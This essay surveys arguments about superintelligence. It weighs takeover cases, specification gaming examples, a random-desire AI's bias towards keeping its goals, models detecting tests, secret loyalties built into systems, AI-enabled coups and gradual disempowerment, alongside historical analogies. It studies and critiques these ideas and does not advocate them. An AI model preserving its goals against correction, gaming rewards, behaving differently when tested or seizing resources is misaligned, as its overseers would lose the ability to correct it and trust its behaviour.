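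In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, would get its desires at random. He then uses decision theory to work out what Sia would probably do. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. Gallow finds only three general biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that lead to more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources.

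Sia's bias towards keeping its desires comes from comparing the outcomes available either way. Suppose Sia can choose between two outcomes if it keeps its desires, but is certain to get a third if it changes them. If its ratings of the three outcomes are independent random numbers from the same range, one of the first two will have the highest rating two-thirds of the time, so Sia will keep its desires that often.

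Gallow's last bias is less alarming than it sounds, because having more choices doesn't necessarily mean having more power or safety. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Most of its possible plans begin with Russian roulette, so a random Sia would probably play, despite a one-in-six risk of death.

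Other philosophers have questioned the argument's foundations. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that rationality about means does not require agents to preserve their goals. Gallow's result could still hold, since he claims only that an agent is often more likely to keep its desires than to change them. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If it means making success more probable, for instance, the account must specify what that probability is compared with.

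Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. That seems right for machines with random desires. But developers train machines to behave in particular ways, so evidence about what training produces is more useful.

### Whether developers can build in the aims they want

Here the case for optimism is that:

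1. Developers want their machines to have aims that are good for people.
2. They can find out what aims a machine has and correct bad ones.
3. Their methods will keep working as the machines become superintelligent.

The first premise holds for many developers but not necessarily for everyone who might build or use such a machine. The other two are technical. Training can go wrong because developers reward something slightly different from what they want. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, developers wanted an AI system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick. The system learned to stand the red brick on its end instead.

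Training can also produce an aim that works only in familiar conditions. Another system learned to open chests with keys, but it also learned to collect keys for their own sake. In a new setting with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad thinks we can learn little about superintelligence from these examples, because the systems were so simple. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that a language model can understand what someone means by an instruction, beyond its literal wording, which makes the crudest failures less likely. It is weaker evidence about the model's aims, since a machine with bad aims could also know the right answer.

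Developers would also need to notice bad aims before they could correct them. Thorstad grants that even current systems are hard to interpret, so developers may miss some mistakes. But he points out that no known system's aims have gone wrong in new conditions nearly as badly as a catastrophe would require. That is a fair point about the evidence so far, but the evidence comes from systems much weaker than a superintelligence.

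A model's behaviour is better evidence of its aims than its answers to questions about ethics, but models often detect that they are being tested, so good results are limited evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

Self-improvement makes the third premise harder to defend. Chalmers warned that even if every generation of machines tried to pass on its values, it could make mistakes. If each of the 49 rounds in the earlier example of a hundredfold gain had an independent 99% chance of preserving good aims, all 49 would succeed only 61% of the time. The odds would be much better if the machines could find and repair earlier mistakes, but they would try to only if they had kept enough of their original aims.

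### Whether merging would remove the problem

Kurzweil's argument avoids the question of how machines would treat people by denying that they would be separate:

1. People will add machine intelligence to their brains, or copy their minds into computers, until most of their thinking is nonbiological.
2. The resulting minds will keep human aims.
3. No separate machine will become powerful enough to threaten them.

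On Kurzweil's figures, the machine part would eventually do nearly all of a merged person's thinking. If that part had different aims from the brain, it isn't obvious that the brain's aims would decide what the person did. Developers would still have to give the machine good aims, even though it was part of a person.

Copying a human mind might preserve more of our values. Chalmers thought a machine based on a particular person would probably share that person's basic values, including the bad ones, and he saw this as a reason to prefer such machines if people could build them first. Bostrom also thought a copied mind might inherit the original person's motives, but warned that the copying, or later improvements, could corrupt them. People want different things, so even perfect copies of the first few people to merge with machines might not look after everyone else.

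People who merged with machines would also have to keep pace with machines that have no human part. Developers can put a new AI model on millions of chips at once, while a brain implant requires surgery and months or years of trials. Chalmers thought people who wanted to match the machines would probably have to give up their biological brains entirely. By late 2026 AI systems were proving famous theorems, while brain implants were mainly helping people who had lost movement or speech. Unless implants start to catch up quickly, superintelligent machines will arrive before merging can produce people who match them.

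Those machines might then work out how to let people catch up, but only if they, or the people who controlled them, wanted to. People would therefore need machines with good aims before merging was possible, so they could not rely on merging to make the machines safe.

### The case that everyone would die

The best-known pessimistic argument is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone. In outline, the argument is:

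1. Developers grow AI systems and do not design them in detail. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the behaviour looks right, but nobody can read the system's aims from the numbers.
2. The resulting aims will match what the developers wanted during training but differ from it in new conditions.
3. Very few of those aims would be best served by a world full of healthy, free people.
4. A superintelligence would take the resources it wanted, and people could not stop it.
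5. Developers would have only one chance, because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it.

None of this requires the machine to be hostile. Gallow quotes Yudkowsky's older remark that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

Gallow's criticism of random desires does not refute this version, because the second step of this version is about how training works. Yudkowsky and Soares support that step by comparing training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and sweet food helped them do so because it contained energy. But people came to want the sweetness itself, and eventually invented sweeteners without calories.

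The comparison with human evolution shows that selecting for behaviour can produce unexpected aims. But unlike natural selection, which has no plan and cannot inspect motives, developers can choose the training material, look for warning signs inside a model and retrain it when they find a problem. The human example is also only a partial failure, since most parents still care a great deal about their children. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires that even aims close to the intended ones be fatal, which is a much stronger claim than that training is imprecise.

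A machine that cared even a little about people might spare them. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a machine that could use the rest of the solar system would give up very little by leaving people alone. This is the best reason to doubt the third and fourth steps together, because it means a machine's aims could be far from ideal without being deadly. The argument depends on the machine giving people some positive weight. Chalmers thought that people could not expect to survive in the long run if a powerful machine was merely neutral about their existence.

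Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that a catastrophe would not require malice, but they deny that every capable AI must seek power. They add that extinction needs more explanation than a disaster, because people live in many places and survivors might adapt. This is a good objection to scenarios that begin with an accident, but it is less persuasive when a superintelligence has a lasting reason to remove people, since it could keep trying.

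Long arguments also leave room for doubt at every step. Thorstad sets out a more cautious argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose six steps run from powerful AI becoming possible by 2070 to a catastrophic loss of human power. Someone who was 90% sure of each step, assuming the earlier ones, would be 53% sure of the conclusion. That is well short of the near-certainty Yudkowsky and Soares express, though few people would accept that much risk of catastrophe from any other technology.

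The claim that developers get only one chance is the hardest to assess. They get many chances to find and correct mistakes in weaker models, but Yudkowsky and Soares think those lessons will not carry over, because a model that can't defeat humanity has never had the option of doing so. If a model's aims change only gradually as it becomes more capable, developers should see signs of trouble in time to respond. If its aims change suddenly, or matter only once it is powerful enough to act on them, developers would get little warning even after a long series of safe models.

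## Whether obedient machines would be enough for a good outcome

If developers made superintelligent machines that did whatever their owners asked, people would no longer have to fear the machines' own aims. The outcome would still depend on who gave the orders and what they wanted.

### The case from abundance

Optimists argue that obedient machines would make ideas and labour so cheap that nearly everyone would live far better. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that intelligence and energy had long been the basic limits on progress, and that both would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He expected AI systems to start finding new insights in 2026, which they did, and thought robots might do real-world tasks in 2027. He expected robots eventually to mine and haul materials and build more robots and data centres, until intelligence cost little more than the electricity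 used to produce it.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), by the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the case in more detail. Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects the time needed to grow cells and run clinical trials to limit the system's speed, but he thinks biology could still make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten.

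He reasons that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for over half of the progress in biology. Small numbers of people make these discoveries, often years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He thinks such discoveries could come ten times as often with many more talented researchers.

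These are some of the things he thought possible within five to ten years of such AI arriving:

| Prediction | Support | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer cases and deaths fall by 95% or more | Death rates already fall by about 2% a year | At that pace a 95% fall takes 148 years, more than the century he compresses |
| Human lifespan doubles to 150 | Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century | Most of that rise came from preventing early deaths, not from slower ageing |
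| Doctors can cure most mental illness | A century of neuroscience in a decade | Some conditions may come from the structure of the brain |
| About half of the health benefits reach even the poorest countries | Past campaigns eradicated smallpox | Corruption and weak institutions |
| Sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's present income per person | Growth of 20% a year, which he calls a "dream scenario" | $2,000 a year becomes about $12,400 in ten years, but only $5,000 in five |

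The case doesn't depend on all of these coming true, or on an intelligence explosion, since halving cancer deaths would itself be an enormous gain. The case is strongest for medicine, where better research leads fairly directly to better treatments. Even in 2024, Amodei saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy or peace in the same way.

Amodei was more worried by January 2026, when he published *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). He still hoped for a century of progress in a decade, but he warned that AI could help governments repress their citizens and could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He also wrote that his earlier essay had suggested sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year, but he didn't mention that the 20% was a dream scenario for poor countries.

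For abundance to make life better for nearly everyone, at least four more things have to be true:

1. No small group takes control of the machines.
2. People have an income when nobody needs their work.
3. Governments and companies keep serving people they no longer depend on.
4. People can still correct their mistakes.

### Who gives the orders

Repressive governments have always depended on soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse to carry out orders. Amodei points out that AI would remove this limit. Machines could fly armed drones, search everyone's messages for signs of disloyalty, and write propaganda tailored to each citizen. They would be useful for this because they obey, so making machines obedient to stop them from pursuing bad aims of their own could make people with bad aims more dangerous.

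A plot to seize power is easier to keep secret if it needs fewer people. Suppose everyone whose help is needed has a 1% chance of exposing the plan. If the plotters need 1,000 people, the chance that nobody talks is about 1 in 23,000. If they need ten, it is 90%. Real plotters watch and threaten one another, so their decisions aren't independent, as this calculation assumes, but a smaller group still has the advantage.

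In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help someone seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later adopts. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. Testing might catch a secret loyalty, but a machine that openly obeys the head of state could pass every test of obedience.

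Rival companies and countries might keep one another in check. Chan and colleagues warn that this works only while nobody can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others", and self-improving AI might give someone that advantage. If a company is six months ahead and its progress becomes ten times as fast, its lead soon amounts to five years of progress at the old pace. But the technology might also spread quickly, and if it helped defenders more than attackers, the world could become more stable.

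Even a lasting balance of power would protect countries from one another better than it would protect citizens from their own governments. Amodei fears a world like the one in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several powers can't defeat one another but each can crush dissent at home.

Altman wants to prevent concentration of power by making superintelligence cheap and widely available once it is safe. That would help, but it would also give powerful tools to people who want to do harm. Amodei thinks AI could guide someone of average ability through making a biological weapon. He would rather have democracies stay ahead, deny China advanced chips, and ban the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. He admits that democratic governments might turn the technology on their own citizens. Neither plan gives much reason to assume power will stay shared without deliberate effort.

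### Income without wages

Most people get their share of what the economy produces by working. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that about 60% of American output has gone to workers for over a century. The paper draws on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argued in 2018 that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved to more complex ones. AI might compete with people at nearly all mental work, which they called "worker-replacing technological change".

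Wages might give little warning. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues base on Korinek's later work, wages rise while machines take over the first tasks, because people become more productive at the rest. Wages then collapse before machines have taken over the last task. In Nordhaus's simulation, though, wages soared because machines never became perfect substitutes for people.

People might also keep some jobs because others want to deal with a human, as Altman expects. Economists add that even someone who is worse than a machine at everything can still do the work where they are least behind. Amodei answers that if machines were thousands of times more productive, dealing with a person might cost more than the person's work was worth.

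But a rich enough society could support everyone without wages. If output grew by 10% a year for 20 years, replacing all of today's wages would then take about 9% of output. It would take 23% after ten years of that growth, and 60% if wages vanished before any growth. So Altman is right that fast growth would make new policies affordable, provided the growth comes before most of the job losses.

Someone would still have to pay. Countries without AI companies would have little to tax, and their people would depend on foreign generosity. For rich countries, Amodei proposes progressive taxes, perhaps aimed at AI companies. He tells billionaires that if they don't support a good version, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". That threat is real as long as the economy needs ordinary people's work and the army might side with them. Billionaires would have less to fear if machines had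 replaced both workers and soldiers.

### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues think that people could lose control of their civilisation without a coup and without any machine disobeying. They call this *gradual disempowerment*, and it works like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them.
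2. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at more and more of this. Companies and governments that hold back fall behind their rivals, so most of them don't.
3. As they depend less on people, they have less reason to please them. People can still vote, strike and boycott, but a strike achieves nothing if machines do the work.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that earn most of their money from AI can use it to lobby against limits on AI, and to persuade the public that such limits are a bad idea.
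5. In the end people can't change course, although every AI system did what its owner asked.

People might stay rich, with good medicine and entertainment but little say in what the economy is for. In a worse outcome, they couldn't afford land, energy or food because AI businesses would outbid them.

The best evidence for the third step comes from states that live on oil revenue. These states need little tax from their citizens and tend to give them less say in government. Amodei accepts this part of the argument, writing that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the whole population.

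This also weakens the hope that redistribution would solve everything. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if the state paid everyone's income out of taxes on AI, people would depend on the state, which would no longer depend on them. The state could threaten to stop the payments, and people could no longer respond by threatening to stop working.

People sometimes keep their influence after others stop needing their labour. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work in most rich countries, yet politicians court them because they vote. Strong institutions protect this influence, but they are run by soldiers, judges and officials, most of whom have a personal interest in how pensioners are treated because they have parents and expect to grow old. Nobody knows whether votes would give people as much influence if machines did those jobs too.

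Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that this scenario shows a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Its feedback loops only make things worse, while in real history people organise, resist and change what a technology is used for. Jedlička expects serious social conflict, the "social singularity" of the title, before the machines are powerful enough to cause the disaster, because people will see the disaster coming.

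This is a strong objection to the idea that disempowerment would happen almost unnoticed. Amodei saw a public backlash against AI growing in early 2026, though he thought much of it was aimed at the wrong problems. But resistance works best while people still have leverage, such as work they can withhold. Governments can tax, regulate and reserve certain decisions for people by law, and they are more likely to do so while they need not only voters' support but also their work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major business decisions AI systems make and how much of the economy's output comes from AI. These measures might show in time whether people were losing that leverage.

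### Mistakes that last

*Value lock-in* is a state in which one set of values or rulers becomes so entrenched that later generations can't change it. It hasn't happened so far because tyrants die, armies change sides, and children disagree with their parents. Obedient machines could weaken all these safeguards. They don't age or change sides, and a ruler could order them to keep enforcing his wishes after his death.

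A small drop in a regime's yearly risk of falling could greatly extend how long it lasts. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has about a 2% chance of surviving for 200 years. If machines cut the yearly risk to 0.01%, that chance of survival would rise to 98%.

Even well-meaning people, not just tyrants, might cause lock-in by ordering machines to permanently protect the laws they considered best. If the governments of 1800 had done that, many countries would still have slavery, and women would not be able to vote.

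AI could also help people find their mistakes. Amodei suggests using it to gather citizens' opinions, look for compromises and better inform the public. He thinks people's basic sense of fairness tends to lead them towards democracy and equal rights in the long run. But he calls his ideas about government vague and perhaps "unrealistically utopian". By 2026 he feared that an AI system that knew someone for years could talk them into almost any ideology. Whether such a system helped people think or did their thinking for them would depend on who controlled it. Better deliberation would also be useless if people could no longer change the rules.

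Altman expects people to make plenty of mistakes with superintelligence and to learn from them. Societies have coped with most new technologies this way. But it works only if people can still try something else after a mistake, and lock-in would prevent them from doing so.

### Three standards for a good outcome

Optimists and pessimists may imagine the same future and still disagree about whether it is good, because they compare it with different things.

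| Standard | Compared with |
|---|---|
| Better than today | Life now |
| Better than without the technology | What would have happened anyway |
| Close to the best possible | The best future people could realistically have reached |

Most of the abundance case uses the first standard, which is the easiest to meet. If incomes grew by 2% a year without any singularity, they would be 4.3 times as high in 2100 as in 2026. A singularity that made people three times as rich by then would leave them better off than today but worse off than if it had never happened. The second standard is a fairer comparison but harder to apply, because nobody can observe the world without the technology, which might have had steady growth or a shrinking population and a nuclear war.

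MacAskill (2025) uses the third in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Moorhouse. In the first essay, Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, he puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects a future in which it survives to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, the expected value of the future would be 8% of the best. Removing every risk of extinction would raise it to 10%, while making the surviving futures twice as good would raise it to 16%.

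Survival might achieve so little because a great future requires many things to go right at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a model in which the future's value is found by multiplying together how well each of these things goes. If there are ten of them and people achieve 80% of what is possible on each, the future is only 11% as good as it could be.

The model can't represent a future worse than nothing, because every factor is above zero. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls this a major mistake, because people could easily create a future with more misery than happiness. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* argues that a low-scoring future need not be bleak. Today's world without any harm or pain might still achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, but most people would be delighted to live there.

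The same future can be good by one standard and bad by another. Suppose that in 2100, ten billion people live to about 150 in good health and have ten times today's average income. Machines do nearly all the work and enforce a charter that a few governments and companies agreed on in the 2040s. The charter guarantees everyone an income and has ended war. It also lets farmers keep animals in conditions that most people have come to think cruel, and it gives everything beyond the Earth to the founders' heirs, who leave it unused. People still vote, but the machines stop anyone who tries to amend the charter.

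For people, this is far better than today. It may also be better than a world without the technology, although people in that world could change their own laws, which some would value more than extra income or years of life. Even though the machines have never disobeyed an order, the outcome still falls well short of the best possible, because the same machines could have provided the same health and wealth without the cruelty, under a charter that people could amend. How far short it falls depends on what matters. Someone who thinks it good to create more happy lives would see the empty solar system as an almost total waste, while someone who cares only about the people who exist would hardly mind it.

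### If digital minds can suffer or flourish

This verdict assumes that the machines feel nothing. Suppose they can suffer, and that a trillion of them work for the ten billion people. If only 1% of the machines had miserable lives, there would be one miserable machine for every person. The future could then be worse than today overall, even if it looked better for people.

If digital minds could flourish, they might account for most of the good in the future, because there could be far more of them than people and they wouldn't need farmland or clean air. A paradise for people alone might then contain only a small fraction of the good that was possible. Gradual disempowerment would also be less bad if the machines that took control were happy, because something of value would survive people. An economy of machines that felt nothing would be worthless once the people were gone.

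Obedience makes it harder to find out which of these is true. Developers who train a machine to accept every order cheerfully also train away the complaints that might have shown it was suffering. Behaviour is weak evidence anyway, because a machine that learned from human writing could describe pain without feeling any. If machines have interests of their own, building them so that they can't refuse an order may wrong them even if they never suffer. Some people would compare this to slavery, while others would see no harm in creating a mind that truly enjoys serving.

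Giving digital minds rights would bring back the problem of power. If each had a vote, a company could win an election by making a million copies of one that shared its views. But denying them all the vote could let people go on mistreating most of the minds in the world, which would have no say in the matter.

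## How earlier transformations treated the people who lived through them

People most often compare a singularity with the rise of farming and the rise of industry. Many who lived through those changes gained little or ended up worse off, and some of the benefits took generations to arrive. Most people alive today have gained from both, and optimists expect the next transformation to turn out well too.

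### Shorter farmers, and more of them

People in the Fertile Crescent began to farm about 12,000 years ago. Farming could feed more people on the same land than hunting and gathering, but it may have fed them less well. Much of the evidence is the height of skeletons, because children who go hungry or are often ill grow less. Genes affect height too, and the farmers who spread across Europe had different ancestors from the hunter-gatherers already there, so shorter skeletons don't necessarily mean worse health.

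Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the effect of genes on height from other influences. They collected data on 167 adults who lived in Europe between 38,000 and 2,400 years ago. For each person, they had a height estimate, usually based on the length of the arm or leg bones, and DNA that they used to estimate the genetic effect. Early farmers were about 4 cm shorter than people who lived before farming, and 3.8 cm shorter after allowing for their genes. By the Iron Age, people had regained most of the difference.

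This result is fragile, because only 23 of the 167 people lived before farming and the genetic estimate explained only 8% of the variation in height. When Marciniak and colleagues also adjusted for general ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 cm. If nothing had changed, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about one time in eight. The researchers consider this adjustment too strong, since it partly counts the same genes twice.

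A much larger collection of skeletons raises doubts about whether farming was the cause. Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions*, studied 3,507 skeletons from seven regions and found that in most regions people had started to get smaller before they farmed. In China and the Levant, where people domesticated local plants over thousands of years, body size stayed fairly stable as farming took hold. In central and northern Europe, people later grew taller at about the time the ability to digest milk as an adult was spreading. A gradual change may have been easier on people than a sudden one, though Stock and colleagues warn that migration could explain some of the regional differences.

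Damage to bones is even harder to interpret than height, because healthier populations can leave sicker-looking skeletons. McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026) review this problem, called the *osteological paradox*, in *From Optimism to Opportunity* and regard it as unsolved. Suppose the same disease strikes two villages. In one, weak children die within days, before the disease can mark their bones. In the other, better-fed children survive for years with damaged bones, so an archaeologist could easily mistake the healthier village for the sicker one.

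The same marks can be studied in living people. *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers* (Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues, 2025) examined skull scans of 375 Tsimane adults, who live mostly by farming, fishing and hunting in the Bolivian Amazon. People with small holes in the roof of the eye socket had some signs of weaker immunity and a higher risk of tuberculosis. But the marks did not predict other lung diseases, or the anaemia that archaeologists have often inferred from them. Only 23 people had the marks, which may be a useful sign of poor health but are far from enough for a diagnosis.

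Population growth is better established. In *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014) found faster growth after farming arrived, using both the share of young people in cemeteries and the number of radiocarbon dates from settlements. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* describes a theory that settled life and a cereal-rich diet let women have more children, and that the population at first grew by 1% to 2% a year. In this theory, deaths, especially of infants, then rose to match births because of new diseases, poor diets, dirty surroundings and less breastfeeding.

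The additional child deaths may have been a greater loss than a few centimetres of height. When a population is stable, about two children per woman survive to have children of their own. If births rose from five per woman to eight, each woman would lose about six children instead of about three. Measurements of adult height would not capture these deaths.

People could not easily return to hunting and gathering either, because once farming had increased the population, the land could no longer feed everyone that way. Each family might have had good reasons to farm, even if the result was a way of life that few of them would have chosen.

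### Sixty years of slow wages

The evidence for industrialisation is much better, but economists still disagree about how workers fared. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Allen named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Over the next 60 years output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

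In Allen's explanation, the new machines, factories and cities required a lot of capital. Most of the savings to pay for them came from profits, so profits had to grow before the economy could make full use of the inventions. By mid-century, there was enough capital for wages to rise along with output.

Other estimates make the pause shorter or shallower. The main critic, Crafts (2020), corrected Allen's output figure and listed several competing wage estimates in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*.

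| Estimate for 1780 to 1840 | Increase |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, as Allen gave it | 46% |
| Output per worker, corrected by Crafts | 39% |
| Real wages, as Allen gave them | 12% |
| Real wages, using Allen's own cost-of-living index | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

If Clark is right, wages rose faster than output per worker. Allen replied that some of Clark's changes to the price index made it worse, and that even Clark's figures show a pause in wage growth. Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer the two more optimistic series.

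Crafts disagrees with Allen mostly about who received the gains. The price of British cloth fell quickly while food stayed expensive. Mill owners judged wages against the price of the cloth they sold, while workers judged them against the price of bread, so workers could keep their share of national income even though their wages bought little more than before. Crafts estimates that this share rose from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, while Allen estimated that it fell to 44%. In Crafts's account, profits grew at the expense of landowners, not workers.

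The two accounts are similar, however, on workers' living standards. Crafts found that the purchasing power of wages rose by only about 12% between 1770 and 1820. He blames slow productivity growth, as output per worker rose by just 16% in those 50 years. He also points out that the population was growing so fast that, under earlier conditions, real wages would have fallen by about a quarter, so even a small rise was an achievement.

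Higher incomes also came partly from longer hours. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018) estimates that to earn as much as a worker on a yearly contract, a labourer had to work fewer than 150 days a year in the Middle Ages and more than 300 during the Industrial Revolution. Much of that increase came before 1780, so it can't explain all of the later rise in income. But a family that doubled its income by working twice as many days would have had more goods and much less rest, and a wage series based on yearly income doesn't measure the lost rest.

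### Longer lives came later still

The Bank of England's *how does technological progress impact work*, a set of slides from 2018, gives these figures for life expectancy at birth:

| | 1811–20 | 1861–70 |
|---|---|---|
| London | 36.0 | 37.7 |
| Large towns | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| Small towns | 35.3 | 38.0 |
| Countryside | 43.3 | 46.5 |
| England and Wales | 41.1 | 41.2 |

Life expectancy rose everywhere in the table, but the national average hardly changed because so many people moved from the countryside to towns, where people died younger. Manchester grew from 75,000 people in 1801 to 351,000 in 1871. In the 1810s a baby in a large town could expect to live almost 11 years less than one in the countryside. A labourer who earned more by moving to a factory town might therefore also have been more likely to lose a child.

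The later gains were large. On Allen's figures, real wages in 1900 were two and a half times as high as in 1780. In the 1890s, about one baby in seven in England and Wales still died before its first birthday, compared with about one in 250 today. Life expectancy is now roughly 80.

British workers waited about two generations of 30 years for wages to rise quickly, and about four for infant deaths to start their long fall after 1900. A worker born in 1780 was probably dead before either happened. The descendants of early farmers waited far longer. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016), a study of 407 skeletons from central and southeastern Europe, describes a gradual recovery over 6,000 years, or about 200 generations.

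Very roughly, 90 billion people were born between the start of farming and 1850, and 15 billion have been born since. So most people born since farming began died before industrialization could make them rich or help their children survive.

### Who counts

The British figures leave out many people whose lives industrialisation changed. By the 1850s most of the raw cotton in British mills came from the American South, where enslaved people grew it. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860. Demand from the mills made slavery more profitable and helped it spread westwards. Industry's first 80 years look much worse when these people are included than when judged by Lancashire wages alone.

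In India, cheap machine-made cloth from Britain took work from hand spinners and weavers, while Britain ruled a growing part of the country. Life expectancy there was still below 25 in the early twentieth century. Allen mentions that the chance to move to Australia, Canada or the United States helped raise British wages, though he thinks it mattered less than productivity and capital. Settlers had taken much of the land in those countries from the people who already lived there.

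Farmed animals may be the largest group that such accounts ignore. People now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, or about ten for every person. Most are chickens, and many live in crowded sheds and have been bred to grow so fast that they can have trouble walking. Industrial methods have made meat cheap largely by keeping far more animals in much worse conditions.

| Who is counted | Farming | Industry |
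|---|---|---|
| People who lived through the change where it began | Many more people, probably in worse health in some places | Slow wage growth at first, and shorter lives in large towns |
| Enslaved and colonised people of the time | Too little evidence | Terrible losses for many |
| Most people alive today | A large gain | A large gain |
| Farmed animals | Food and protection, but captivity and slaughter | Much worse for most, in far greater numbers |

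Adding up the rows requires a view about what matters. Someone who thinks it good to create more lives worth living could approve of farming even if each farmer was worse off than a hunter-gatherer. If the population grew tenfold and average welfare fell by 20%, total welfare would be eight times as high. Someone who cares about average welfare would call the same change a loss.

Two people who accept every figure in the life expectancy table could still disagree about whether industrialization made the world better, depending on how much weight they give to animal suffering. Someone who gives a chicken's suffering even a small fraction of the weight of a human's might conclude that the modern world contains more misery than the preindustrial one, while someone who gives it no weight will see the past 200 years as the greatest improvement in history.

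It is also hard to say that farming or industry made people today better off, because without them different people would have met and had different children, and almost nobody now alive would exist. We can still say that people's lives today are better than lives were then, but the people living these better lives are mostly not the ones who were harmed by the changes.

### Neither paradise nor annihilation

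Nuclear technology, a third case, inspired predictions as extreme as those about a singularity. In 1909 the chemist Frederick Soddy imagined that people who could control atomic energy would thaw the poles and turn the world into a garden. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, expected electricity "too cheap to meter". A year later Bertrand Russell and a group of scientists including Albert Einstein warned that a war with many hydrogen bombs might end the human race. The novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said in 1960 that if the arms race continued, some of the bombs would certainly go off within ten years.

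Nuclear power now supplies about 9% of the world's electricity, and people still pay for it. The bombs the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed more than 100,000 people, but no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Snow was wrong about the date. Russell and Einstein warned about a war that hasn't happened, but that doesn't refute their warning.

Eighty-one years without a nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The chance of getting through that period without one would have been 44% if the annual risk had been 1%, and 92% if it had been 0.1%. Someone who first thought these two risks equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of only about 68%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record rules out only an annual risk above about 3.6%.

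People who look back will always find that humanity survived, because a war that killed everyone would have left nobody to look back. This matters less for a war that left survivors, since they could see that the run of years without such a war had ended.

Near misses are better evidence about the risk of nuclear war than the number of years without one. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to use it, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, persuaded him not to. If those accounts are right, a nuclear attack was avoided because Arkhipov happened to be on that submarine.

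Governments also worked to reduce the danger through hotlines, inspections and treaties. They did so partly out of fear of annihilation, so the warnings may have helped prevent what they predicted. The same could happen with AI, but controlling it would be harder in some ways. Nuclear bombs need uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can look for, while anyone with the right computers can copy software. AI could also make plans of its own, which a bomb can't do.

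### What changes when people are no longer needed

Throughout both earlier transformations, people remained the most capable beings on Earth. Farms and factories needed their labour, which gave workers some bargaining power. The clearest example followed the Black Death, which killed almost half of England's population in the fourteenth century. Humphries and Weisdorf find that labour's share of income rose markedly afterwards because workers had become scarce. Parliament tried to cap wages by law. AI that could do people's jobs would have the opposite effect to the plague, as if millions of workers who needed no wages had arrived.

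Full automation would also remove the mechanism that ended the wage pause Allen describes. In his model, wages caught up because new capital made workers more productive and employers still needed them to run the machines. If machines could run themselves, more capital would raise output without raising the demand for workers. The later rise in wages is therefore good evidence about machines that work with people, but hardly any about machines that replace them completely.

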